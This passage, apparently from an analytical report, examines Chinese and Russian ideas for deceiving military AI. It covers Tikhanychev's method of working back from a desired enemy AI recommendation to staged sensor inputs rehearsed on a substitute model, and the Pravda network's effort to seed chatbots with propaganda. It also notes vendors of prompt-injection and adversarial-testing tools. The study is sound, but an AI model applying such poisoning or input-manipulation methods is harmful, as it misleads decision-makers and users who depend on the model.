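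Feedback is much faster in electronic warfare. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes Chinese research on programs that classify radio signals and adjust jamming and deception in real time. Such a program could try a false echo, check whether the enemy's radar changed frequency, and try another within seconds. This is probably the most realistic form of algorithm-against-algorithm combat because the program can measure the radar's reaction, although it still can't determine what the radar's operators believe.

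On the same page as Xu and Shi's 2021 article, Zhao Xiangang proposed keeping what the PLA learned in a "vulnerability library". He distinguished permanent weaknesses from those that appear only in certain conditions. His example of a permanent weakness was the American reliance on networks. He cited two rules of thumb, that a network's power grows with the square of the number of connected points and that its complexity grows with the cube. By those rules, doubling the points would make a network four times as powerful and eight times as complex. His example of a conditional weakness came from the Chinese civil war, when Communist commanders trapped a strong Nationalist division in mountains where its heavy equipment became a burden.

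Zhao was writing about armed forces in general, but his distinction helps show how long knowledge of an enemy's AI would last. A weakness in one model may disappear when the owner retrains the model. If the owner updates it every three months and each update has a 30 per cent chance of removing the weakness, the weakness has a 24 per cent chance of surviving a year and a 6 per cent chance of surviving two. A weakness in the sensor lasts longer. If a heat camera can't tell a real engine from a good heater, a better model may not help much.

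A library of weaknesses in enemy AI would also need someone to remove outdated entries, which is difficult when the enemy doesn't disclose its updates. A commander who relied on a weakness that no longer existed might be worse off than one who had never heard of it.

Unexpected behaviour would lose its value too, because the enemy would record it and could add it to the training data. It may also attract attention the first time. Zhang and Meng expect algorithms to pick out what matters in a mass of data by looking for unusual deviations. Such a program might be unable to identify what a launcher was doing in a field, but it could still flag the launcher for an analyst.

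A simpler way to be unpredictable is to choose routes at random, which requires no knowledge of the enemy's model. If a unit takes the fast road nine times out of ten, the enemy can predict its route correctly 90 per cent of the time by always guessing the fast road. If the unit tosses a coin between the fast road and a slow one, no model can predict its route correctly more than half the time, however good its data. But the unit then takes the slow road five times out of ten instead of once, which may be too often for a force that has to escape before return fire arrives.

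The PLA would also have to be careful about using its own AI models to plan such deceptions. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a *PLA Daily* warning about models that change the facts to suit their users' biases. Such a model might tell an officer that a ruse would fool the Americans because the officer already believed it would.

### Chinese counter-AI products

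Graham and Singer found Chinese companies marketing products that fit each part of the plan. Most of the products would also be useful against an enemy without AI.

| Company | Advertised products | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors | Hiding equipment |
| Yangzhou Spark | Camouflage nets and suits, stealth coatings, smoke generators, signature simulators, radar reflectors | Hiding equipment and imitating it |
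| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts worked by remote control | Decoys |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | Generators of false targets, radar decoy rounds, simulators of hostile radars and radios | Deception and training |
| Balu Electronics | Simulators of communications jamming | Training and testing |
| Tencent Cloud | Mock attacks on large models, and tools that block prompt injection, tainted data and leaks | Protecting models |
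| Qi'anxin | Simulated attacks, and monitoring of what goes into and out of a model | Protecting models |
| RealAI | Automatic test cases that try to fool a model | Testing models |

The moving parts on JX Gauss's inflatable radars show how a company can improve a decoy without having AI in mind. A radar vehicle whose antenna never turns looks suspicious to a person watching drone footage, and may also look suspicious to software that compares successive frames.

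The electronic products are harder to interpret. A device that plays back hostile radar signals can confuse an enemy's receiver, but it can also train Chinese operators or test Chinese equipment. Balu's simulators create a crowded radio environment, which a unit with no plans to attack computers might still want for an exercise.

Graham and Singer argue that the software companies' defensive tools also sharpen the skills needed for attack. This is reasonable, since someone who tests a model has to learn how it fails. But RealAI's program generates inputs and checks how the model responds, so its user needs access to the model. A PLA team could run it on a captured model or a substitute, but not on an American targeting program it had no access to.

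A product listing doesn't prove that the PLA has bought the product, that it works as advertised or that anyone has tested it against AI. Many of these products also have other customers, since a bank may want to protect its chatbot and a foreign army may want inflatable radars. A contract would be better evidence of military demand, and a record of a unit training with the product would be better still.

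### Has the PLA adopted the plan as doctrine?

Graham and Singer write as if counter-AI warfare has largely entered the PLA's routine. They say the PLA treats the enemy's AI as a set of targets and "assigns work to hit each part". They cite exercises, including drills with real and fake targets, and newspaper articles that urge commanders to practise overruling bad advice from their machines. They also cite recent guidance on how units should collect, label and track data, which affects training scenarios and performance scores. This guidance is their best evidence, because it changes how the PLA judges its units. But it concerns the quality of the PLA's own data and includes no instruction to attack an enemy's data.

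Other outside specialists are more cautious. Goldstein told the South China Morning Post that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics", which suggests that it was still developing them. Morris and colleagues describe the study of enemy planning and operations as a growing field within the PLA, and they read the May 2025 article as a call to develop strategies against AI. PLA writers would have had less reason to call for such strategies if the PLA had already adopted them. The newspaper that published the article also has limited authority, which is another reason to doubt that the article describes adopted strategy.

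The plan fits well with system destruction warfare, which has firmer official support than the plan itself. Officers trained to attack an enemy's networks and command posts would need no new doctrine to bomb a data centre or jam its links. Attacks on the learned models themselves, such as poisoning their training data or feeding them inputs calculated to cause errors, would need new skills and perhaps new units.

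The PLA may lack those skills. Morris and colleagues found *PLA Daily* contributors complaining about incompatible equipment, data that one part of the force could not share with another, and officers who preferred intuition to analysis. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese experts worried about how the PLA collects and manages data and how it tests military AI. If the PLA can't reliably measure when its own models fail, it will find it even harder to predict when an enemy's models will fail.

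The complaints were still appearing in November 2026, when Zhang Xicheng wrote in *PLA Daily* that some units with new equipment still planned operations from old experience (*Striving to Be First on the Intelligentized Track*, 2026). He warned that without shared data and trained people, even advanced equipment would be scattered "technological ornaments", and that technology that stayed in laboratories and on display stands would never become combat ability. Zhang was urging the PLA to adopt AI faster and did not discuss attacking an enemy's AI, but units that plan this way are unlikely to be studying how an American model makes its decisions.

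The PLA doesn't publish its combat regulations, so it could have an official method for attacking AI that outsiders don't know about. But it has a dictionary of military terms, *Junyu*, whose latest edition includes new words and meanings, according to a headline beside China Military Online's *How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age*. An entry for counter-AI operations would be stronger evidence that the PLA had adopted such a method than another newspaper article would be.

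## Does Russia have a concept of counter-AI warfare?

Russian military writers do not seem to have a name for attacking an enemy's AI, and there is no known Russian counterpart to the plan in *PLA Daily*. A few Russian authors have written about deceiving enemy computers, one of them as early as 1995. Outsiders who describe a Russian approach mostly infer it from older practices: military deception, a theory of steering an opponent's decisions, and electronic attacks on enemy command.

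### What do Russian military journals discuss?

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) surveys Russian military and security journals from January 2014 to October 2024 and identifies seven shared assumptions about AI. Russian authors expect AI to improve command and robots to take over much of the fighting. They see AI as a cheap way to offset a richer opponent's strength, as a source of information superiority and as a change in the nature of military power. They also think that AI will affect nuclear deterrence and that Russia needs its own AI to remain a sovereign great power. None of these assumptions is about attacking an enemy's AI. A survey of broad themes could miss a handful of articles on the subject, but probably not an established doctrine.

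Such a doctrine would most likely appear in *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the flagship journal of the Russian General Staff. In April 2021 the journal printed an overview of AI in future war by Vasiliy Burenok, a reserve major general and leading theorist of military AI. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink 2021) reproduces his list of nine areas in which armed forces could use AI. The list includes cyberattacks and propaganda but not attacks on enemy AI. Burenok mentions countering an adversary's autonomous systems, but as an aim of the United States. In the same issue, Galkin and Stepanov wrote about a related subject, the security of AI in military systems. Puranen and Kukkola cite them on the difficulty of building combat robots and on strategic stability.

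Later articles also concentrate on what Russia should do with AI. In 2022 the research organisation CNA translated Russian journal articles, including one on countering drones and one on the legal regulation of military AI. *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application* (Nikolaev and Abramov, 2025) examines the risks of using AI in the analytical work of Russia's own military staffs. *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (Zatsarinny and Ivanov, 2025) discusses how to introduce AI.

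The fullest Russian treatment of deceiving enemy AI comes from outside the armed forces. Oleg Tikhanychev wrote *Battlefield informatization* in 2023 or later, while he was a deputy department head at a Russian IT company. He says he is the first to formulate the problem. This is exaggerated, but he would have had little reason to say it if the army already had a recognised theory to cite.

Russian officers may still have the idea without a name for it. In the 1970s, Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about reflexive control, the theory of steering an opponent's decisions. No Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term at the time, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. Official thinking is also partly hidden. In 2022 the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces, and Puranen and Kukkola warn that debates in the journals do not entirely match what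 the ministry prepares for.

### Maskirovka

Maskirovka, literally "a little masquerade", is the Russian tradition of concealment, imitation, feints and disinformation. *A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016), a US Army monograph, lists its traditional military aims as achieving surprise, influencing what the enemy does and preserving one's own forces. The Russian army had a school of maskirovka as early as 1904. Borisov (2024), in *Maskirovka*, considers that the practice has since become doctrine.

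Russian commanders apply maskirovka at every level of war, from a single position to national strategy, and coordinate it centrally. The levels depend on one another, so a false campaign plan will fail if the enemy can easily see what the troops are really doing, and even a perfect dummy tank achieves little if the enemy already knows the real plan. Maier also notes that American doctrine directs deception only at enemy forces, while Russian doctrine doesn't forbid deceiving civilians or even Russia's own troops.

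Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, describes a Cold War example in which Soviet authorities tried to make their nuclear missiles look more formidable than they were. The authorities knew that foreign military attachés attended Soviet parades, which were among the few places where attachés could legally gather military information. They therefore paraded fake missiles with huge warheads to suggest that each missile carried several warheads. They expected the attachés to report every detail to Western intelligence services, and knew that the Western arms industry also studied the parades closely.

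The Soviets planted more false evidence so that intelligence services checking the story would find apparent confirmation. Thomas says they wanted foreign scientists to waste time and money trying to copy technology that did not exist, but gives no evidence that any Western laboratory did.

The tyres on Russian bombers and the dummy launchers in Ukraine belong to the same tradition, and neither requires a special theory of AI. The false evidence planted about the missiles shows the limits of cross-checking as protection for an AI system, because comparing two sources does not help much if the enemy has falsified both.

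### Reflexive control

Reflexive control means feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose what you want. He must believe that the decision is his own. This is more ambitious than maskirovka, which can succeed just by hiding something. Soviet researchers developed the theory from the early 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre, its leading authority, defined it as a process by which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another.

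The method starts with a model of how the opponent decides. Russian theorists call the opponent's habits, experience and ideas a "filter", which separates useful information from useless and true from false. The deceiver looks for a weak point in the filter and supplies information that will pass through it.

Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military theorist, ranked reasoning about the enemy's thinking by degrees. A commander who ignores what the enemy thinks has a degree of zero. If he hides his launchers in the woods because the enemy always searches the roads, his degree is one. If he realizes the enemy has noticed that launchers are usually in the woods, and so parks them beside a road, his degree is two. According to the theory, the side with the higher degree is more likely to win.

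Thomas gives an example from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. Police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building soon and possibly killing the parliament's speaker. Within minutes, the speaker and another leader came out and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. Thomas says only that the military "reputedly" used reflexive control here. The leaders might have sent the crowd to the television station anyway, so the example illustrates how the method is meant to work but is weak evidence that it worked.

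In 1995 Ionov listed four ways of influencing an enemy's decisions. The last column of this table is an inference about AI and not part of his theory.

| Ionov's method | His examples | Likely use against an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threats, shows of force, limited strikes | Little direct use, because software feels no fear |
| False information | Mock installations, false links between units, "lost" documents | Decoys, false signals and planted text |
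| Influencing how the enemy decides | Publishing a distorted doctrine, following an apparent routine | Staging patterns for a model to learn |
| Changing the time available | Starting combat unexpectedly | Rushing the staff into accepting advice unchecked |

### From a commander to an AI adviser

Leonenko had already applied the theory of reflexive control to machines in 1995. He argued that forces must act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people, and that such systems do not respond to what sways a person. He expected computers to make reflexive control harder in some cases, because they process data quickly and may expose a trick, and easier in others, because they lack human intuition. This comes close to counter-AI warfare, although Leonenko was writing about computers in general.

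Tikhanychev develops the idea for AI decision-support systems, citing Israel's Gospel, which identifies targets, and Fire Factory, which plans air strikes. He proposes controlling what the enemy's sensors collect so that the enemy's own software gives the commander a misleading picture. This is neither hacking nor the traditional deception of a commander. He calls it an inverse problem, in which the deceiver treats the software as a "black box" and works back from the output he wants to the inputs that would produce it.

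For this he borrows a notation from computer science, the Hoare triple, usually written:

{P} Q {R}

This means that if conditions P hold before program Q runs, result R will hold afterwards. In the military version, Q is the enemy's software and R is the decision the deceiver wants. The deceiver can change some of the facts in P but not others, and his task is to find changes that lead to R.

In an invented example, an army plans to attack in the south and wants the enemy's reserves to go north. The enemy's AI adviser gives each sector points for signs of an attack and recommends sending the reserves to the sector with more. The deceiver would proceed as follows:

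1. Estimate how the adviser scores the evidence, perhaps by testing a substitute model. Here it gives five points for a column carrying bridges, two for a headquarters radio and one for a supply convoy.
2. Work out which evidence can be changed. The army can hide some bridges and radios in the south and fake others in the north, but it can't hide its convoys.
3. Find a combination of changes that puts the north ahead.
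4. Show the false evidence where the enemy's sensors will pick it up, and watch whether the reserves move.

| Evidence | South, real | South, as shown | North, real | North, as shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging columns | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Headquarters radios | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Supply convoys | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Points | 24 | 15 | 4 | 20 |

An AI adviser is in one respect easier to deceive than a general, because a deceiver with a good copy of it can rehearse the trick thousands of times. Tikhanychev thinks such copies may be easy to find, since developers usually build on one of a few ready-made models. His list of these models weakens the argument, because it includes image generators such as Midjourney, which a headquarters is unlikely to use for planning. Even if the enemy did start from a public model, later training and secret data could make its answers differ from the public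 version's.

Retraining can also undo the deception. If the enemy learns that radios and bridges are easy to fake, it might change the scores to two points for a bridging column, one for a radio and three for a convoy. With the same false evidence, the south then gets 27 points and the north 14, and the deceiver may not find out until the reserves fail to move.

Even if the adviser recommends the north, its users may check its advice. Tikhanychev recounts that in June 1941 Soviet staff officers had no reliable reports of the German advance, so they telephoned the directors of collective farms. The answers, or the lack of an answer, showed them roughly where the front was. A staff that doubts its AI can likewise look for evidence that the enemy did not think to falsify. Tikhanychev acknowledges that armies already compare independent sources and filter out odd results, but warns that these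 methods may fail against carefully designed falsehoods.

He also makes the task sound easier than it is. To show that outsiders can control an AI's conclusions, he cites protesters in the United States who stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Any failure that halted the car was enough for the protesters. Reflexive control is much harder because it has to produce one particular mistake that the enemy's staff will accept and act on.

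In 1999 a Russian naval officer, F. Chausov, offered a way to think about this risk by comparing the result a plan guarantees, whatever the enemy does, with the result it achieves if the enemy behaves as expected. In the invented example, an attack that relies on the deception might take eight of ten objectives if the reserves go north but only two if they stay, a gap of six. A more cautious attack might take five if they go north and four if they stay, a gap of one. Because the enemy may have recently retrained its adviser, planners have good reason to pay attention to the lower figure for each plan.

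### Electronic warfare as an answer to a stronger opponent

Russian forces can deprive an enemy's AI of data without understanding the AI itself. A 2021 chapter from Chatham House, a London think tank, describes electronic warfare as Russia's asymmetric way to counter opponents with better technology. Most American and NATO weapons depend on satellite communications, satellite navigation or fast data links. Russia gives high priority to disrupting these links and the enemy's command posts, so that the enemy reacts slowly and can't fight the way it prefers.

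Jamming a network would degrade an AI adviser along with everything else that relies on it. If jamming delays reports to the adviser by ten minutes, a launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour will have moved five kilometres, and the adviser may recommend firing at a position the launcher has left. Retraining the adviser would not restore the missing reports, although a weapon that carries its own camera and model depends much less on the network.

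Most of the Russian writing on AI and electronic warfare is about using AI to improve jamming. Chatham House describes the Bylina, an automated system that reportedly identifies enemy radios, radars and satellites, chooses which to suppress and sends orders to jamming stations. Observers spotted it in eastern Ukraine in 2018, and the defence ministry planned to deliver it to units by 2025. www1.ru's *Target Recognition* (2024) reports that Yuri Lastochkin, head of Russia's electronic warfare troops, said AI would help select the right interference against enemy electronic warfare systems. At the end of 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still found that Russian authors fitted AI into older theories. They describe AI in Russian thinking as "a tool of disruption and disorganisation", which is different from treating it as a target.

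Chatham House suggests that Russia could combine electronic warfare with deception and reflexive control, but this is the think tank's own inference. It attributes investment in "counter-AI technologies" to the United States and some of its allies. The combination would make military sense only if the jamming were selective, because blocking every sensor would also block the false evidence used to deceive the enemy.

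In the invented example, the deceiver's main problem was that it could not hide its convoys. If it jammed the drones that counted convoys in both sectors, the retrained adviser could use only the evidence from bridges and radios. The south would then score three points and the north eight, so the deception would work again. But the staff would know they had lost their drones and might trust the adviser less.

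### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation that Russians are trying to corrupt AI is about civilian chatbots. It involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network at 150 sites, while *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a French government investigation that found more than 190. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

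Few people seem to read the articles. The German broadcaster DW reports that some of the sites receive about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14 million for the Russian state channel RT. Analysts therefore suspect that the articles are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it doesn't establish who directs the network or why.

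NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the effect in Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to the journalist Jessica Daly, the testers put 15 false claims spread by the network to each of ten chatbots in three styles of question, producing 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 per cent of the answers and debunked it in 48.2 per cent. The remaining 18.2 per cent were inconclusive.

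*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic reply by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), reached a very different figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two cities. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those used the sites to support a falsehood.

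Almost all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that other media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, and find little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's results, which list debunked claims separately.

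Alyukov and colleagues' own test was small and entirely in English. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 416 different questions would. The researchers also draw too sharp a line between manipulation and data voids. They reason that if Russia had manipulated the models, the network's sites would turn up in answers to many kinds of question. But a propagandist has most to gain by writing about subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially.

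Later tests are more encouraging, though not directly comparable. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that in May 2025 chatbots failed on the network's claims 24 per cent of the time, counting non-answers as failures. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. However, NewsGuard found that Anthropic's Claude, which gave false information in only 3 of 45 answers about the network's claims in May 2025, did worse in a 2026 audit.

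### What does the chatbot dispute mean for military AI?

These tests do not show that the models had learned falsehoods in training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false article may mislead them without changing the model. Misleading a chatbot this way is closer to planting a document than to data poisoning. The difference matters because a military user can block a suspect site at once but may have to retrain a model that has learned from it.

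Blocking known propaganda sites also has limits. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the Pravda network's sites from their training data, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing those sites, so the sites' claims could still reach a model indirectly. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too.

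A military headquarters can restrict its AI to trusted sources more strictly than the operator of a public chatbot can, and a program trained only to recognise vehicles in images does not read news articles. But a military AI adviser faces worse data voids than those on the web. There may be no independent reporting on an enemy brigade behind the front, and the enemy controls much of what the sensors can see. A chatbot asked about a famous event can find many accounts that contradict a lie, while an adviser asked what is inside a particular barn may have only a drone image and an intercepted message, both of which the enemy could have staged.

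## How well has deception worked against military AI?

Armies already practise simultaneously falsifying what drones and radio receivers detect. This has deceived forces that use AI, but it is much harder to show that the AI was at fault. The clearest public case of AI being deceived is an American test in which Marines used a cardboard box to get past a detection system.

### Exercises in China and the United States

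At Zhurihe, Red's decoys drew fire from a Blue Force with AI-assisted targeting, and Blue lost more than half its fire units. The attack took place at night, so Blue probably relied more on heat, radar or radio sensors than on ordinary cameras. Defense One doesn't name Blue's software or say how many decoys the software flagged. It is also unclear whether Blue's officers questioned any of the targets.

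The Blue force was also Chinese. T2COM (2026), a US Army paper, explains that the PLA calls the force that plays the enemy "Blue" because the PLA's own predecessor was the Red Army. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how American targeting software would have performed.

An American brigade from the 10th Mountain Division used almost the same trick, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025). It combined inflatable guns with transmitters that sent false signals. When its opponents attacked, they revealed their positions. Firing reveals a gun's position whether a program or a person picked the target, so the ambush at Zhurihe might have worked just as well against a Blue Force without AI.

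In August 2023, a drone regiment of the Chinese air force added "real and fake targets" to its training, and its pilots had to tell them apart. Defense One does not report how well the pilots did. It describes them sorting the targets, so the training seems to have tested people more than software. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that month on a desert drill in which distant operators flew a GJ-2 armed drone, possibly as part of the same training.

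A Chinese military magazine claimed that a vehicle-mounted jammer deceived a foreign surveillance aircraft with a false radar signature, according to Liu's *Chinese military force tricked a foreign spy plane in South China Sea*. The magazine gave no operational details and did not name the aircraft's country. It is unclear whether the signal fooled software, an operator or both.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

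DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises Paul Scharre's account of one test, from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. People are harder to recognise than tanks because they look different when they stand, walk or carry a weapon. The engineers therefore had a squad of Marines walk around in front of the system for six days to provide examples.

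On the seventh day they held a contest, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. The system detected none of the eight who took part. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA recalled that they could be heard giggling the whole time. Another walked up to the robot hidden behind a fir tree he had stripped.

The AI itself clearly failed here, since nobody jammed the system or overruled it. It missed Marines whom a human sentry would have heard giggling, because it had learned what walking people look like and the Marines no longer looked like that.

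If the system had had a one in three chance of catching each Marine, all eight would have got through only about 4 per cent of the time, so its real chance against these tricks was probably lower. But eight attempts is a small sample, and two Marines under one box hardly count as separate attempts.

The Marines also apparently knew what the system had learned from, because their own squad had supplied the examples. An enemy seldom has that advantage. Scharre said the result did not indicate what AI could do even in 2023, and a current model trained on far more images would probably recognise a somersaulting man. He expects other unusual cases, however, and an enemy will look for them.

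### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite photographs from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Ukraine was also acquiring missiles such as the Storm Shadow, which use an infrared camera to compare the scene ahead with stored images of the target.

TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* argued early on that Russian crews meant the tyres to spoil this comparison. It cited Russian warships in the Black Sea as a precedent. Their crews had blacked out large areas of the ships with heat-suppressing paint at about the time Storm Shadow arrived. Others suggested that the tyres gave some physical protection against drones.

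In September 2024, TWZ reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed the image-matching explanation. But the transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) shows that Moore spoke more generally. Moore gave a "classic unclassified example" in which tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many vision models to recognise the plane from above, and did not mention Russia or any missile in that passage. Moore may well have had the bombers in mind, though, because the host, Gregory Allen, had just been talking about changes in Russian tactics.

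The remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some vision models, but it doesn't establish why Russian crews put them on aircraft. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never explained the practice. By October 2024, crews at Olenya, an air base inside the Arctic Circle, were putting up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024), which cites The Barents Observer. Russian commanders evidently thought the method worth repeating, but tyres are so cheap that commanders wouldn't have needed much proof that it worked.

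TWZ describes no case of a missile failing to recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Proof that the tyres worked would require something like a recording from such a missile. TWZ also reports that Russians painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, but gives no evidence that a weapon aimed at one.

### Decoys and surprise in Ukraine

Russian troops set out dummy launchers in Ukraine mainly to fool human drone operators. A count of the drones that hit them would show how often decoys fool machines only if it separated the targets that pilots chose from those that software locked on to in the last seconds of flight.

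Vision models also make many mistakes when no one is trying to deceive them. In *ST1.0*, Wu, Lian and colleagues trained tank detectors at a Chinese army academy on simulated drone images, then tested them on a public image collection and on pictures from the war in Ukraine. They measured average precision, a score that rewards finding tanks and penalises false alarms. The best scores on the two test sets were 54.5 and 42.3 per cent, and average scores fell as the pictures came closer to real combat.

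Wu and colleagues weren't studying deception. Camouflage may have lowered some of the scores, but smoke, damage or an unfamiliar angle could also have done so. Similarly, if a drone with such a detector flew past a tank, the crew could not be sure that their camouflage net was the reason.

At the CSIS event, Allen said that, according to a colleague who studies the war, vision models used there must change every week because Russian tactics do. This suggests that new tricks often work for a short time. But this is a specialist's judgement, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses or how much of the loss is due to deliberate deception.

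Ukraine's attack on the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 shows that deception can still surprise an army with many sensors. *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), written by two American officers for Small Wars Journal, describes how Ukraine did it. Only a handful of senior officers planned the attack. Ukraine spread the message that it could not mount an offensive before 2025, and moved units towards the border on the pretext of training or exchanging equipment. It then used air defences and electronic warfare to disrupt Russian intelligence and command.

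The officers do not claim that Ukraine fooled any AI. Jamming kept information from Russia, and the cover stories gave harmless explanations for what Russia could still see. A detector could have identified every Ukrainian vehicle correctly without revealing that the training was a pretence.

Iraq made a similar mistake in 1991. Iraqi observers noticed extra fuel tankers and bridging equipment before the American-led coalition attacked through the desert. Iraqi leaders dismissed these as routine rotations or exercises because they expected the main attack elsewhere. Better detection software would have given them more clues but might not have changed their minds.

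### Iran in 2026

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran gave Iranian forces many chances to deceive AI-assisted targeting. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

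Iran probably deceived some of the attackers. According to analysts cited in The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes*, Iran used decoy sites widely, which may have drawn strikes away from working missile launchers. They believe many of the places hit contained dummies. Their assessment covers the campaign as a whole and doesn't show whether people or AI systems mistook the dummies for real launchers.

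Iranian state media made a stronger claim in July, when Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) reported that footage of American strikes showed hits on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV has an interest in making the strikes look wasteful. It also argued that the Americans had run out of worthwhile targets. If so, some commanders may have known what they were hitting and not been deceived.

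Even accurate footage of wasted strikes would not show how common they were. If only 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets were decoys, the attackers would still have hit 130 decoys, enough for Iran to fill a long film.

Some of the most popular evidence of decoys was fake. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that videos of Iranian inflatable tanks, supposedly part of a fleet of 900,000, were AI-generated. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) reports that an image that seemed to show a bomb crater where someone had painted an aircraft on the ground carried a hidden watermark from one of Google's image generators. Some viewers suspected that a helicopter in a genuine Israeli strike video was a decoy, but no official confirmed this.

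Iran may have had real decoys despite the fake videos. According to The National, Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes said the American government had effectively told satellite companies not to publish images of the conflict. That made it harder for outsiders to check either side's claims.

The United States also used decoys, but the ADM-160 wreckage that Newdick and Rogoway describe doesn't show how Iranian radars responded or whether those radars used AI.

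Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Deception is still possible, because a program that labels a convincing dummy "missile launcher" is also doing what its makers trained it to do. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, insisted that a human always made the final decision, which would mean that a person also failed to catch any decoy that drew a strike.

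### Why is it hard to blame the AI?

The public record probably leaves out many of the most useful cases of deception against military AI. An army whose targeting software has been fooled has good reason to keep quiet, because an enemy who found out would repeat the trick. The deceiver also has reason to keep quiet, since the victim could retrain the model. Each side may still publicise a success to embarrass the other or impress its own troops.

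Different causes of failure also look alike from outside. If a drone flies past a hidden launcher, the launcher's crew can't tell whether camouflage fooled the software, jamming cut the video link, the operator looked away, or the software would have missed the launcher even without camouflage. The American missile-recognition program failed its test without any enemy interference, but an enemy who had set out decoys that day might have thought they caused the failure.

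*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, led to questions about the Pentagon's use of AI. Outdated information, a model's error or a rushed human check might cause a strike on the wrong building even without enemy deception.

The drone's owner is better placed to find the cause, but only with records of the camera footage, the model's output and the operator's actions. To tell whether the AI made the outcome worse, the owner would also need to compare the unit with a similar one that didn't use AI. For example, if a unit with AI fired at 40 out of 100 decoys and one without it would have fired at 35, the AI added only five mistakes. If the unit without AI would have fired at ten, the AI added 30. The account of Zhurihe includes no such comparison.

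| Case | Reported result | Main source of the claim | Evidence that would show the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurihe | Blue fired at decoys and lost over half its fire units | The winning commander, through Defense One | Blue's software records and a repeat without AI |
| Marines' test | The system detected none of eight Marines | A DARPA official, through Scharre | The test itself shows it |
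| Bomber tyres | No known effect on a weapon | TWZ's reading of Moore's remark | A recording from a missile that failed to recognise a bomber |
| Kursk | Ukraine surprised Russia | Two American officers | Records of AI advice to Russian commanders |
| Iran | Decoys may have drawn strikes | Analysts and Iranian state media | Maven's records for a strike on a known decoy |

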